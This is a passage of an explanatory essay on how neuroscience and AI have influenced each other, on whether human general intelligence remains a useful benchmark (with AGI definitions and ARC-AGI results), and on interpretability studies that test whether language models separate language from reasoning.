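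The agent's version of replay is also much simpler than the brain's. It trains on individual memories picked at random while it plays, whereas the rat's cells repeat whole sequences, often during rest or sleep. Another DeepMind team had the agent replay experiences with a large temporal-difference error more often, and this beat random sampling on 41 of the 49 games. Hassabis and colleagues compared this with evidence that the hippocampus favours events that led to high reward. The resemblance is loose, since unexpectedly bad outcomes can also produce large errors. The developers could also have chosen this method without knowing about the rat research, because a network can learn most from what it predicted badly.

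### Attention

Zador and colleagues list attention among the ideas AI took from neuroscience, but the early papers better support an origin in machine translation. In 2014 the usual translation network read a sentence, compressed it into a single list of numbers of fixed length, and produced the translation from it. It translated long sentences badly because the list was too short to hold them. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave the network access to all the original words at every step, through a weighted average of them. To translate "la maison bleue" into English, a network might put 85% of the weight on "bleue" when producing "blue", and most of the weight on "maison" when producing "house".

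Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio described this as learning to align the two sentences, already a standard step in translation software, and also as a form of attention. In 2017 a team at Google built the transformer around the same kind of operation. They removed the part of the network that processed words one after another, mainly because it prevented them from spreading the work over many chips.

Neuroscience may still have had some influence. In 2014 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published an image network that looked at one patch of a picture at a time, and they compared it with the way people direct their gaze. Such ideas were common in the field when the translation researchers chose the word "attention", and a name can give researchers ideas about what to try next. But a transformer doesn't have to select a small part of its input to process, as a brain does. A language model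 with 1,000 tokens of text calculates about 500,000 weights in each attention head of each layer, even if most of them are close to zero.

In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that the transformer's attention operation is mathematically equivalent to one step of memory retrieval in an updated Hopfield network, a model of memory that John Hopfield proposed in 1982. This suggests that attention and memory have more in common than their names imply, but the transformer's designers did not start from Hopfield's model. Judging by the papers, attention has the weakest claim of the four to an origin in neuroscience.

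### Counting citations

Writers can pick case histories that suit their argument. Counting how often the two fields cite each other across thousands of papers reduces this problem. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, reports such an analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). Duarte found that the connection is real and growing but narrow. Neuroscience borrows mostly tools from AI, while much of what AI borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts. In Duarte's view, the machinery of recent AI draws surprisingly little on neuroscience.

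Tools such as DeepLabCut are easy to recognise. Neuroscientists released it in 2018, adapting a network first trained on ordinary photographs to track an animal's paws or snout in video. A laboratory can use it without taking a view on whether the brain works like a neural network. If classical concepts, such as those Hubel and Wiesel contributed, still make up much of what AI borrows, then the citations are mainly evidence of the value of old neuroscience. They give little support to the claim that this decade's brain maps and recordings will be equally useful to engineers.

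AI has spread unevenly within neuroscience as well. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, studied 855,691 papers that 421 neuroscience journals published between 1970 and 2020. About 3% of them (26,374) had an AI-related keyword in the title or abstract. Fontaine used a language model to map the papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, and found nine clusters. Since the 1990s, AI has been most closely involved with research on neurodegenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's.

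Citations between the papers showed that AI methods developed for one research topic rarely passed to researchers on another. Fontaine infers that AI has not become a general tool for neuroscience. The study stops in 2020, before most laboratories had used an LLM, and it leaves out conference papers, where AI researchers publish much of their work. It supports Duarte's account of what neuroscience took from AI, but it did not measure how much AI took from the brain.

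The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page lists two commentaries on Duarte's analysis. One argues that the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers is a substantial footprint, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. In a field growing as fast as AI, the number of such papers can rise while their share falls. If they went from 500 out of 5,000 to 4,000 out of 200,000, their number would grow eightfold while their share fell from 10% to 2%. Borrowing from neuroscience would be less typical, but there would be more of it to learn from. The point about parallels is weaker, since experience replay and attention both resembled something in the brain without clearly coming from it.

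The other commentary argues that citation graphs may underestimate the influence of neuroscience, and suggests tracing it through the people who carried ideas between the fields. Hassabis, for example, took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, with research on memory and imagination, before co-founding DeepMind. Sutton's first degree was in psychology, as was Geoffrey Hinton's. Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation, kept working on neural networks through years when most AI researchers had given up on them, partly because he was convinced that the brain must learn in a similar way. Such a conviction can sustain a line of research without appearing in any reference list.

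This kind of influence is hard to measure, though, and people can easily exaggerate it. A researcher's training shows which ideas were available, but not which one led to a discovery. Sutton knew the animal experiments well in 1981 and still needed several more years to find the algorithm.

Citation counts can understate or overstate the influence of neuroscience on AI. Engineers who use convolutional networks today have no reason to cite Hubel and Wiesel, so a count misses that influence. DeepMind's two papers on its Atari agent show how a count can overstate it. The 2013 paper cites no research on the hippocampus and the 2015 paper does, although the replay method had hardly changed.

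David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, has worked in both neuroscience and AI. He spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and has also held an appointment at Stanford. The Transmitter interviewed him for *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). In the magazine's summary, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still inform AI in the long term.

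Sussillo's own research has mostly moved in the short-term direction, from AI to neuroscience. In a 2013 study with Valerio Mante, Krishna Shenoy and William Newsome, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and reported either the colour or the direction of movement, depending on a cue. The team trained an artificial network on the same task and found that information about both features reached the units that made the decision, where the relevant feature was selected. Recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex fitted this account better than the older idea that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature earlier. The network gave neuroscientists a new hypothesis about the brain, but the result didn't show engineers how to build a better network.

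### What would have happened otherwise

Neuroscience's influence on AI matters to whether the brain is a useful blueprint only if AI would have developed more slowly or been worse without it. Case histories and citation counts cannot show this, because that would require knowing what engineers would have invented if neuroscience had not existed.

Engineers might have found some of these ideas without neuroscience. By the 1960s they were sliding small filters over images to find edges, for signal-processing reasons, so someone might have put trainable filters into a network without knowing about the research on cats' vision. Samuel's draughts program and Lin's replay store suggest that engineers could have found the other methods too. But this evidence is not clean, because neuroscience already existed and could have influenced these people. Lin, for example, was training neural networks,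 which owed something to McCulloch and Pitts.

A fair count would also include the ideas that engineers took from the brain and later dropped, but nobody keeps such a list. Numenta, a company that set out in 2005 to build AI on a theory of the neocortex, is one candidate, since the leading models use transformers and not its design. If engineers tried 200 ideas from neuroscience and four became standard, that would be a much weaker record than four out of ten. Comparing neuroscience with mathematics and physics would also require the success rates of ideas from those fields, which nobody has counted either.

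It is just as unclear from the history when engineers would have arrived at convolutional networks without Hubel and Wiesel. The networks became dominant only after 2012, when researchers had large collections of labelled images and fast graphics chips. The loss would therefore have been small if engineers had reached the design by 2005, but enormous if they had needed until 2025.

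## Whether human general intelligence is still a meaningful benchmark

The main argument for keeping people as the standard for AI is that general intelligence means breadth and the ability to learn unfamiliar things. A good chess program can beat every person alive and be unable to play draughts. An ordinary adult plays both badly, but can also follow a recipe, calm a crying child, fill in a tax form and learn a new card game in an evening. On this view, a machine that beats people at one task, or at a hundred, has not matched them until it can do the rest as well.

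The argument was easy to apply when each program did one thing. It is harder to apply to a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits with solving long-standing open problems in mathematics and beating the video game Pokémon FireRed. The more such successes a single model has, the harder they are to dismiss as narrow. Anyone who still wants to use the argument has to list the abilities that make up human breadth and test for them. They also have to assume that people are a good example of breadth, which Yann LeCun denies.

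### Definitions of general intelligence

Part of the trouble is that people use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in different ways. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and is one of Burnell's co-authors, independently coined it in 2001.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort the definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. Under OpenAI's charter, systems must outperform people at most economically valuable work, so paid tasks count and a system must already be able to do them. Hassabis's standard, any cognitive task people can do, also includes unpaid tasks but excludes physical skills such as walking.

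In 2019 François Chollet, who designs tests for AI, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. A program that needs ten million games to reach a level that a child reaches in fifty is much less intelligent than the child by this definition, even though the two end up playing equally well.

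Legg and Marcus Hutter left people out altogether. Their measure, which they called universal intelligence in 2007, adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The score works as a definition, but researchers can only approximate it in a test, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

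### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He thinks the phrase is a grand name for human-level intelligence, and that people feel general only because they don't notice the problems they can't solve. They are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore its enormous tree of possible moves. No robot can do what a cat does, though computers have been able to do calculus for decades.

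Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a brain could learn anything computable, because he regards brains, like today's large AI models, as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. On chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

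LeCun replied that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could in principle compute anything, but would be horribly inefficient at the vast majority of problems. Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors repeated the point in February 2026, writing that people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of the problems that exist.

A rough count shows how small a share of possible tasks a human brain could learn. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible pictures made of 8 by 8 squares that are each black or white. A rule that sorts these pictures into "yes" and "no" can give either answer for each one, so there are 2 to the power of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible rules. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses and each stores 32 bits, which is a generous estimate, it holds 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there are at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different brains.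 The first exponent is more than 5,000 times the second, so almost all rules about these small pictures are beyond any brain, however long it studies.

The no-free-lunch theorem is a related result about learning. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997, for algorithms that search for good solutions, and a similar result holds for algorithms that learn from examples. Suppose a hidden rule labels each of four pictures "yes" or "no", so there are 16 possible rules. A learner sees the labels of three pictures and has to guess the fourth. Exactly two rules fit any three labels, and they give the fourth picture opposite labels. So if all 16 rules are equally likely, every learner is right half the time. This includes a learner that expects similar pictures to have similar labels, because it gains under some rules exactly what it loses under others.

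A learner can only do better than chance overall if some rules are more common than others and its assumptions suit the common ones. Our world has such regularities, since objects persist and similar causes tend to have similar effects. The no free lunch theorem therefore rules out a system that is best at every conceivable problem, but it allows one that can learn nearly everything worth learning here. Hassabis accepts the theorem, and his argument only requires that the second kind of system be possible. Goldfeder and colleagues also use the theorem against definitions of intelligence that cover every computable task, and add that a fixed amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. The energy argument is weaker against Legg and Hutter, whose formula gives very little weight to most of those tasks.

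Most of the 2^(1.8 × 10¹⁹) rules are also useless, because they are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern. Nobody is worse off for being unable to learn them. The benchmark's value depends on how many useful tasks humans cannot do. LeCun's side can name several, including top-level chess, echolocation and statistics with a very large number of variables. Hassabis's side can answer that people have managed much of this by building chess computers and sonar. Whether that counts depends on whether the standard is a person alone or a person with tools, and researchers face the same difficulty when they test AI models.

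### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. This avoids checking an endless list of tasks, which is their objection to OpenAI's definition.

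Their view is close to Chollet's, but they object to benchmarking progress specifically against human intelligence. They accept that comparisons with people can be useful early on, but argue that a system that improves through self-play or large-scale simulation can pass human level without imitating anyone. They are right that a human baseline is no help for tasks that no person can do. Half of their own definition still needs one, though, because showing that a system exceeds people at every human task requires knowing how well people do. The other half depends on which tasks are useful, and they don't define "useful".

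Their more contentious claim is that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones. They write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and evidence that training a network on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. They distinguish specialization from building human knowledge into a system, which Sutton's bitter lesson warns against. Engineers might need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein predictor, but they would still do well to train it mainly on proteins.

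The leading language models fit this view poorly, since the same system writes software, proves theorems and plays video games. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared training can help when tasks have a common structure. They also point out that some large models send each input to a specialised part of the network, which they count as specialisation. But if a general model that matches the specialists counts as a set of specialists, it is hard to see what result could prove the claim wrong. It is easier to defend the more practical version, that a company with a limited budget and one important problem should build for that problem, but this has little bearing on whether human breadth is sensible to measure.

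### Testing one ability at a time

In October 2025, a group that included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, proposed a score for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains of ability, each worth ten points, and uses tests adapted from those psychologists give people. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and finding which results rise and fall together.

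| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

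These figures support the argument for the human standard. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for forming lasting memories, such as recalling the gist of a story later or remembering a user's preferences between conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time were narrower than well-educated people overall, though far smarter on some tasks. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its 57% score is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do.

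The total score is less informative than the scores for each domain. A model with full marks in nine domains and zero for storing memories would score 90%, which seems close to the goal, but as an office assistant it would need someone to explain the job again every morning. The total also depends on the choice to weight the domains equally, which was made to reward breadth.

A deeper problem is that the ten domains describe how abilities vary among people. Psychologists find it informative to test whether someone can repeat a long string of digits backwards, because people who can do this tend to do well on other tests of reasoning. A language model can have the whole string in its input, so its success may not be evidence of how well it reasons, and a test that is valid for people may not be valid for a model. Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce this risk by testing many small abilities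 separately, so that a strength in one is less likely to hide a weakness in another.

Burnell and colleagues, whose framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, rely more heavily on direct comparison. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, the system and a large sample of adults take the same range of unpublished tests under the same conditions. The sample should represent adults who have finished secondary school or the equivalent. The system's result for each faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms.

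Suppose a system is compared with 1,000 adults and outperforms 990 of them at reasoning, 980 at generation, 950 at memory, 940 at problem solving, 900 at perception, 870 at attention, 800 at executive functions, 700 at social cognition, 450 at metacognition and 120 at learning. Its average percentile is 77, well above a typical person's, but it is below the median in metacognition and learning. Under the framework, this means it has significant cognitive weaknesses and would probably struggle in at least some real situations. Developers could start by improving learning, where it did worst.

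The next step up in the framework is a system that scores above the median in all ten faculties. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would meet this standard. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be larger, but most people would still fail. Matching an ordinary adult is therefore less demanding than being at least ordinary at everything. People get by with their weak spots by choosing suitable work and asking others for help, and a company could arrange the same for an AI system.

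Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with invented systems but do not score real ones. They found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many good tests are also public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. They recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, instead of the bare model, which makes the results more realistic but harder to interpret. For example, looking up a historical date on the internet tests a system's ability to search but not its memory. At minimum, they require that people in the comparison get the same tools.

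### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet built a test, ARC-AGI, to go with his definition. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no knowledge, so the solver can't get far on facts it memorised in training.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition built around the test, gives scores of 97% and 98% for the two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the designers kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. Every puzzle in it can therefore be solved by some people, but a typical person might not solve them all.

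AI did very badly on the second version at first. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to the paper by Chollet and colleagues that introduced the test, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25%. In November, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

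The third version, ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026 and consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment to learn what the objects do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, tested the games beforehand and between them could solve every one.

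The score depends on how many actions the player needs, which measures how much experience it takes to learn the game. For each level, the scoring formula divides the human baseline by the model's number of actions and squares the result. ARC Prize describes the baseline as the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. A model that finishes a level in ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 1% for it, and a model has to match or beat the baseline on every level to get 100% overall. Around half of the people who completed a level took more actions than the median, and someone who needed one and a half times the median would get 44% for that level, so hardly any individual tester can have scored 100% overall.

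| Model | Result in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The March and July figures come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the last three rows come from Faisal. The two setups use different harnesses, the software that controls a model's tools and memory. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses the developer's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

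Critics of the higher numbers regard the adapted setup as special help. When OpenAI announced the AGI era based on the 99.9% score, The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasted it with the 62.7%. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which also treats every developer's model alike. But the adapted setup is closer in one important way to the conditions of the human testers, who kept their train of thought between moves and didn't have to play from written notes alone. This memory seems to account for most of the difference in scores. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% at its highest setting without it.

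In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is close to the measure Goldfeder and colleagues want, the speed of learning something new. However, the model had been trained on an enormous amount of text before its first game, and Chollet's definition also takes prior experience into account.

### After the gap closed

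When ARC Prize previewed the games, it wrote that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted in The Decoder). In January 2026, Hassabis told an audience at Davos that AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Eight months later, the gap on this test had closed, about six months after launch. Chollet had expected that to take about a year.

Such rapid improvement makes low scores look less trustworthy as evidence of a missing ability. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but fail at simple games, and then tripled its score by changing two settings, one to keep its reasoning and one to compress its history. Software by Zeng and colleagues has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and plan with it. This raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing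 the model's weights. The result partly measures the ingenuity of the people who came up with this approach. Still, for these games, language models turned out to need better software around them, not the fundamentally different design that scores of under 1% in the spring could have suggested.

ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This caution is fair because its games are small, with fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. Passing could be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. But each version of ARC-AGI is built around what people can still do and models can't, and the next, planned for early 2027, is about inventing new ideas. This is a good way to direct research but a poor way to estimate the overall distance between AI and people, because testing only what models do badly makes them look less capable than they are.

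Standards for AGI have shifted. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. His point about breakthroughs looks weaker after the mathematics of 2026. His point about learning from experience matches the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing memories. That kind of learning is different from learning a game within one session. Along with physical skill in unfamiliar places, it is the main reason to think that an ordinary adult still has abilities that the leading models lack.

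The opening argument therefore holds in a narrower form. Wins on separate tasks don't add up to breadth, and people remain the only available example of a single system with all these abilities, so comparing AI with them is the most practical way to find what is missing. But the comparison has to use a list that researchers fix in advance, as Burnell and colleagues propose, or the standard will keep changing. It also stops being informative once a model is ahead. Knowing that GPT-6.2 Astra beats the median player doesn't help to compare it with its successor, and open problems in mathematics have no human score. On those tasks, LeCun's advice to drop the human benchmark is sound.

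### Results and mechanisms

Burnell and colleagues drew their ten faculties from psychology and neuroscience, so knowledge of people helped them design the test. But they deliberately measure what a system can do, not how it does it, and cite Marr for the distinction. A system could score high on memory by writing everything to a file and searching it. It would do the same job as the hippocampus, but their algorithms would have hardly anything in common.

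In the ARC-AGI games, GPT-6 Astra kept records in its own compact, algebra-like notation, with coordinates for each object and ordered lists of moves. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote map readers, search programs and small software libraries for individual games, which none of the human testers could have done in the time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of a language model each write programs that might transform the grids correctly, and another step inspects and revises their answers. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design and training, with no decisive component. The ones he lists are engineering choices, such as compressing the model to fit on fewer chips.

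Successes like these show that a system can pass the tests without a brain-like design. Researchers hope that some small brain-inspired models they have tried on ARC puzzles will pass too, but that would show only that such a design can work. To find out whether the brain-like parts had helped, researchers would have to remove them and run the test again.

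## Language and thought in the brain and in language models

People use one set of brain areas for language and other areas for reasoning. Some neuroscientists therefore concluded that a model trained to predict text might master language without learning to reason, and need a separate system for reasoning. This is one of the few findings about the brain that has led to a specific suggestion for AI design, and researchers have since looked inside models to test the suggestion.

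### Two kinds of competence

The suggestion rests on a distinction that *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) draws between two kinds of skill. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. In English, it includes knowing that "blick" could be a word but "bnick" could not, and that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are" because of "dogs", even though "bedroom" is nearer to the verb. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and social understanding.

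A sentence can show competence in grammar without competence in reasoning, or the reverse. "Every nurse on this ward works nights, and Priya works nights, so Priya must be a nurse on this ward" is good English, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because Priya might be a security guard. "All nurse this ward is work night, Priya nurse this ward, so Priya she work night" breaks several rules of English, but its conclusion does follow.

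We usually hear fluent language from people who can also think, so we come to expect the two skills together. Mahowald and colleagues warn that this expectation leads people to wrongly assume that a fluent AI system must reason well, or that a system that reasons badly can't be a good model of language.

### The evidence from people

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which rises in brain areas that have just been active. To find someone's language areas, researchers scan the person reading sentences and then reading lists of made-up words such as "blunker" and "stowlaf". The areas that respond more to the sentences make up the language network, which lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. The researchers then give the same person other tasks and check whether those areas respond.

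*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of research on the brain's language network. This network responds to speech, writing and sign language, and is active both when people understand sentences and when they produce them. It barely responds when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Those tasks activate the multiple demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult tasks. A third network, the theory of mind network, responds when people work out what someone else believes or wants.

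Code is a particularly good test because, like a language, it has a vocabulary and a strict grammar. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, found that people reading code rely mainly on brain areas used for many kinds of demanding task. A second fMRI study, *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned 15 programmers with at least five years' experience. Reading code activated areas that overlapped with those for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, mathematics, but were distinct from the language network. Reasoning doesn't seem to need to start from sentences either. In *Seeing inferences*, volunteers drew simple logical conclusions from wordless scenes, and the brain areas involved closely resembled those used for verbal reasoning.

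Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but brain injuries are better evidence of which areas the task needs. People with global aphasia, usually after a stroke, lose almost all ability to speak and to understand speech. According to Mahowald and colleagues, some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain and severe trouble with grammar. All three could still solve sums with brackets, in which the order of the steps depends on the structure of the whole expression, so this ability did not depend on the grammar they had lost.

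Other patients with aphasia reason less well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that patients with more severe aphasia tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests such as Raven's Matrices, which involve completing a visual pattern. This could be because large strokes damage both the language areas and their neighbours, or because people silently talk themselves through hard problems and lose that help when they lose language. Both explanations are compatible with the patients who reason well despite severe aphasia, who show that an adult can reason without language. But the correlation does count against the stronger view that language makes no difference to reasoning.

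Some linguists reject the division between language and thought altogether. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, argues that language creates thoughts, which people use mainly to communicate with themselves. The aphasia cases count against this view but are compatible with a weaker version, because the patients were adults who had learned to count and argue while their language was intact. Fedorenko and colleagues limit their firmest conclusion to mature brains for this reason, and call the evidence on childhood development complex and controversial. This limit matters for AI because a language model gets most of its ability to reason from text. The scans and the aphasia cases show that a mature brain keeps language and reasoning separate, but not whether a system could learn to reason from language.

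### The claim about models

In a paper released in January 2023 and published in final form in 2024, Mahowald and colleagues argued that LLMs had nearly reached human level on the formal side of English but remained patchy on the functional side. In their examples, a simple statistical model trained on *Moby-Dick* continued "The meaning of life is" with "gulped and gone". GPT-2, from 2019, wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote answers that could have come from a person. Grammar improved greatly with more training data and then levelled off at a high standard, but reasoning and social understanding improved less reliably.

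They inferred from this that predicting the next word teaches a model the form of a language but not necessarily how to use it. They pointed out that developers had already begun to supplement next-word prediction, for example with training on human feedback and links to outside software. They also suggested that, to use language as people do, a model might need mechanisms specialised for formal competence and separate from those for functional competence. Engineers could build this division into the model, or it could emerge during training.

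These judgements about performance are out of date, because they describe models up to GPT-4 and the best systems have since become much better at reasoning. The suggestion about mechanisms is still relevant, because it concerns how a model is organised, and researchers can test that in models of any age.

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, raised an early objection to the whole approach. A doctor can test the thinking of a patient with aphasia without using words, for example by asking the patient to compose music. A text-only model receives every test as text and answers in text, so a failure could come from its handling of the wording and a success could come from cues in the wording. Tests of behaviour alone therefore can't separate language from thought in such a model. Experiments on a model's internal parts are a way round this problem, and they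 are much easier to do on a model than on a person.

### Removing the language units

The most direct approach is to repeat the fMRI experiment on a model. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave each of 18 LLMs 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. They recorded the activity of every unit at the output of each layer and labelled the 1% that responded most strongly to sentences relative to the made-up words as language units. They then ablated these units by setting their activity to zero.

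Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", the intact models continued "jumps over the lazy dog", and they still did so after losing a random 1% of their units. Without its language units, one version of Mistral-7B repeatedly produced "fool". Removing even 0.125% of units noticeably harmed performance on three sets of language tests. The same method worked much less well for thinking. AlKhamissi and colleagues found evidence of units that served difficult arithmetic in only three models, and of units that served reasoning about beliefs in only four.

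Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that this doesn't establish a language network. A unit's activity is rarely exactly zero, so setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. The method also selects units with large differences in activity, so it is likely to pick out a few outlier units whose values can be 20 times larger than those of their neighbours. Models depend on these units so heavily that rounding their values can ruin performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have removed something that every task needs. Removing a random 1% of units would be a poor check, since it would miss most of the outliers.

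A follow-up by some of the same researchers strengthens the doubt, at least for reasoning. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 LLMs and five models that also process images. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the units least active during arithmetic hurt performance more than removing the most active ones. On tests about other people's beliefs, removing the "arithmetic" units hurt performance more than removing the "belief" units. This method, borrowed from brain imaging, seems to find something real about language in models, but it has not reliably found the parts responsible for reasoning.

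The method researchers use to choose important units can change which language they seem to find. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of 17 models, units were first ranked by their estimated effect on the output. Removing the units selected for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing those selected for English clearly hurt English more in only five. When units were ranked by the size of their activity instead, the effects for Chinese and English were each significant in seven of nine models. Any single map of a model's "language area" may therefore be unreliable.

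### Comparing circuits

Hanna and colleagues instead looked for the circuit behind each task, a small part of the model, usually less than 5% of its connections, that can do the task almost as well as the whole model. They paired each input with a version that has a different answer. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the cabinet" by "is". They then ran the model on the original input but gave every connection outside the candidate circuit the value it would have had for the altered input. If the model still answers "are", the circuit must contain nearly everything that matters. This avoids replacing values with zeros, since all the values come from ordinary sentences.

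They scored how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour with a measure called faithfulness:

F = (circuit's score − altered score) / (full model's score − altered score)

Suppose the score is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". The full model scores 0.8 on the original question and −0.8 when every connection carries values from the altered question. If the circuit scores 0.56, then F is (0.56 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues used the smallest circuit that reached an F of 0.85 for each task.

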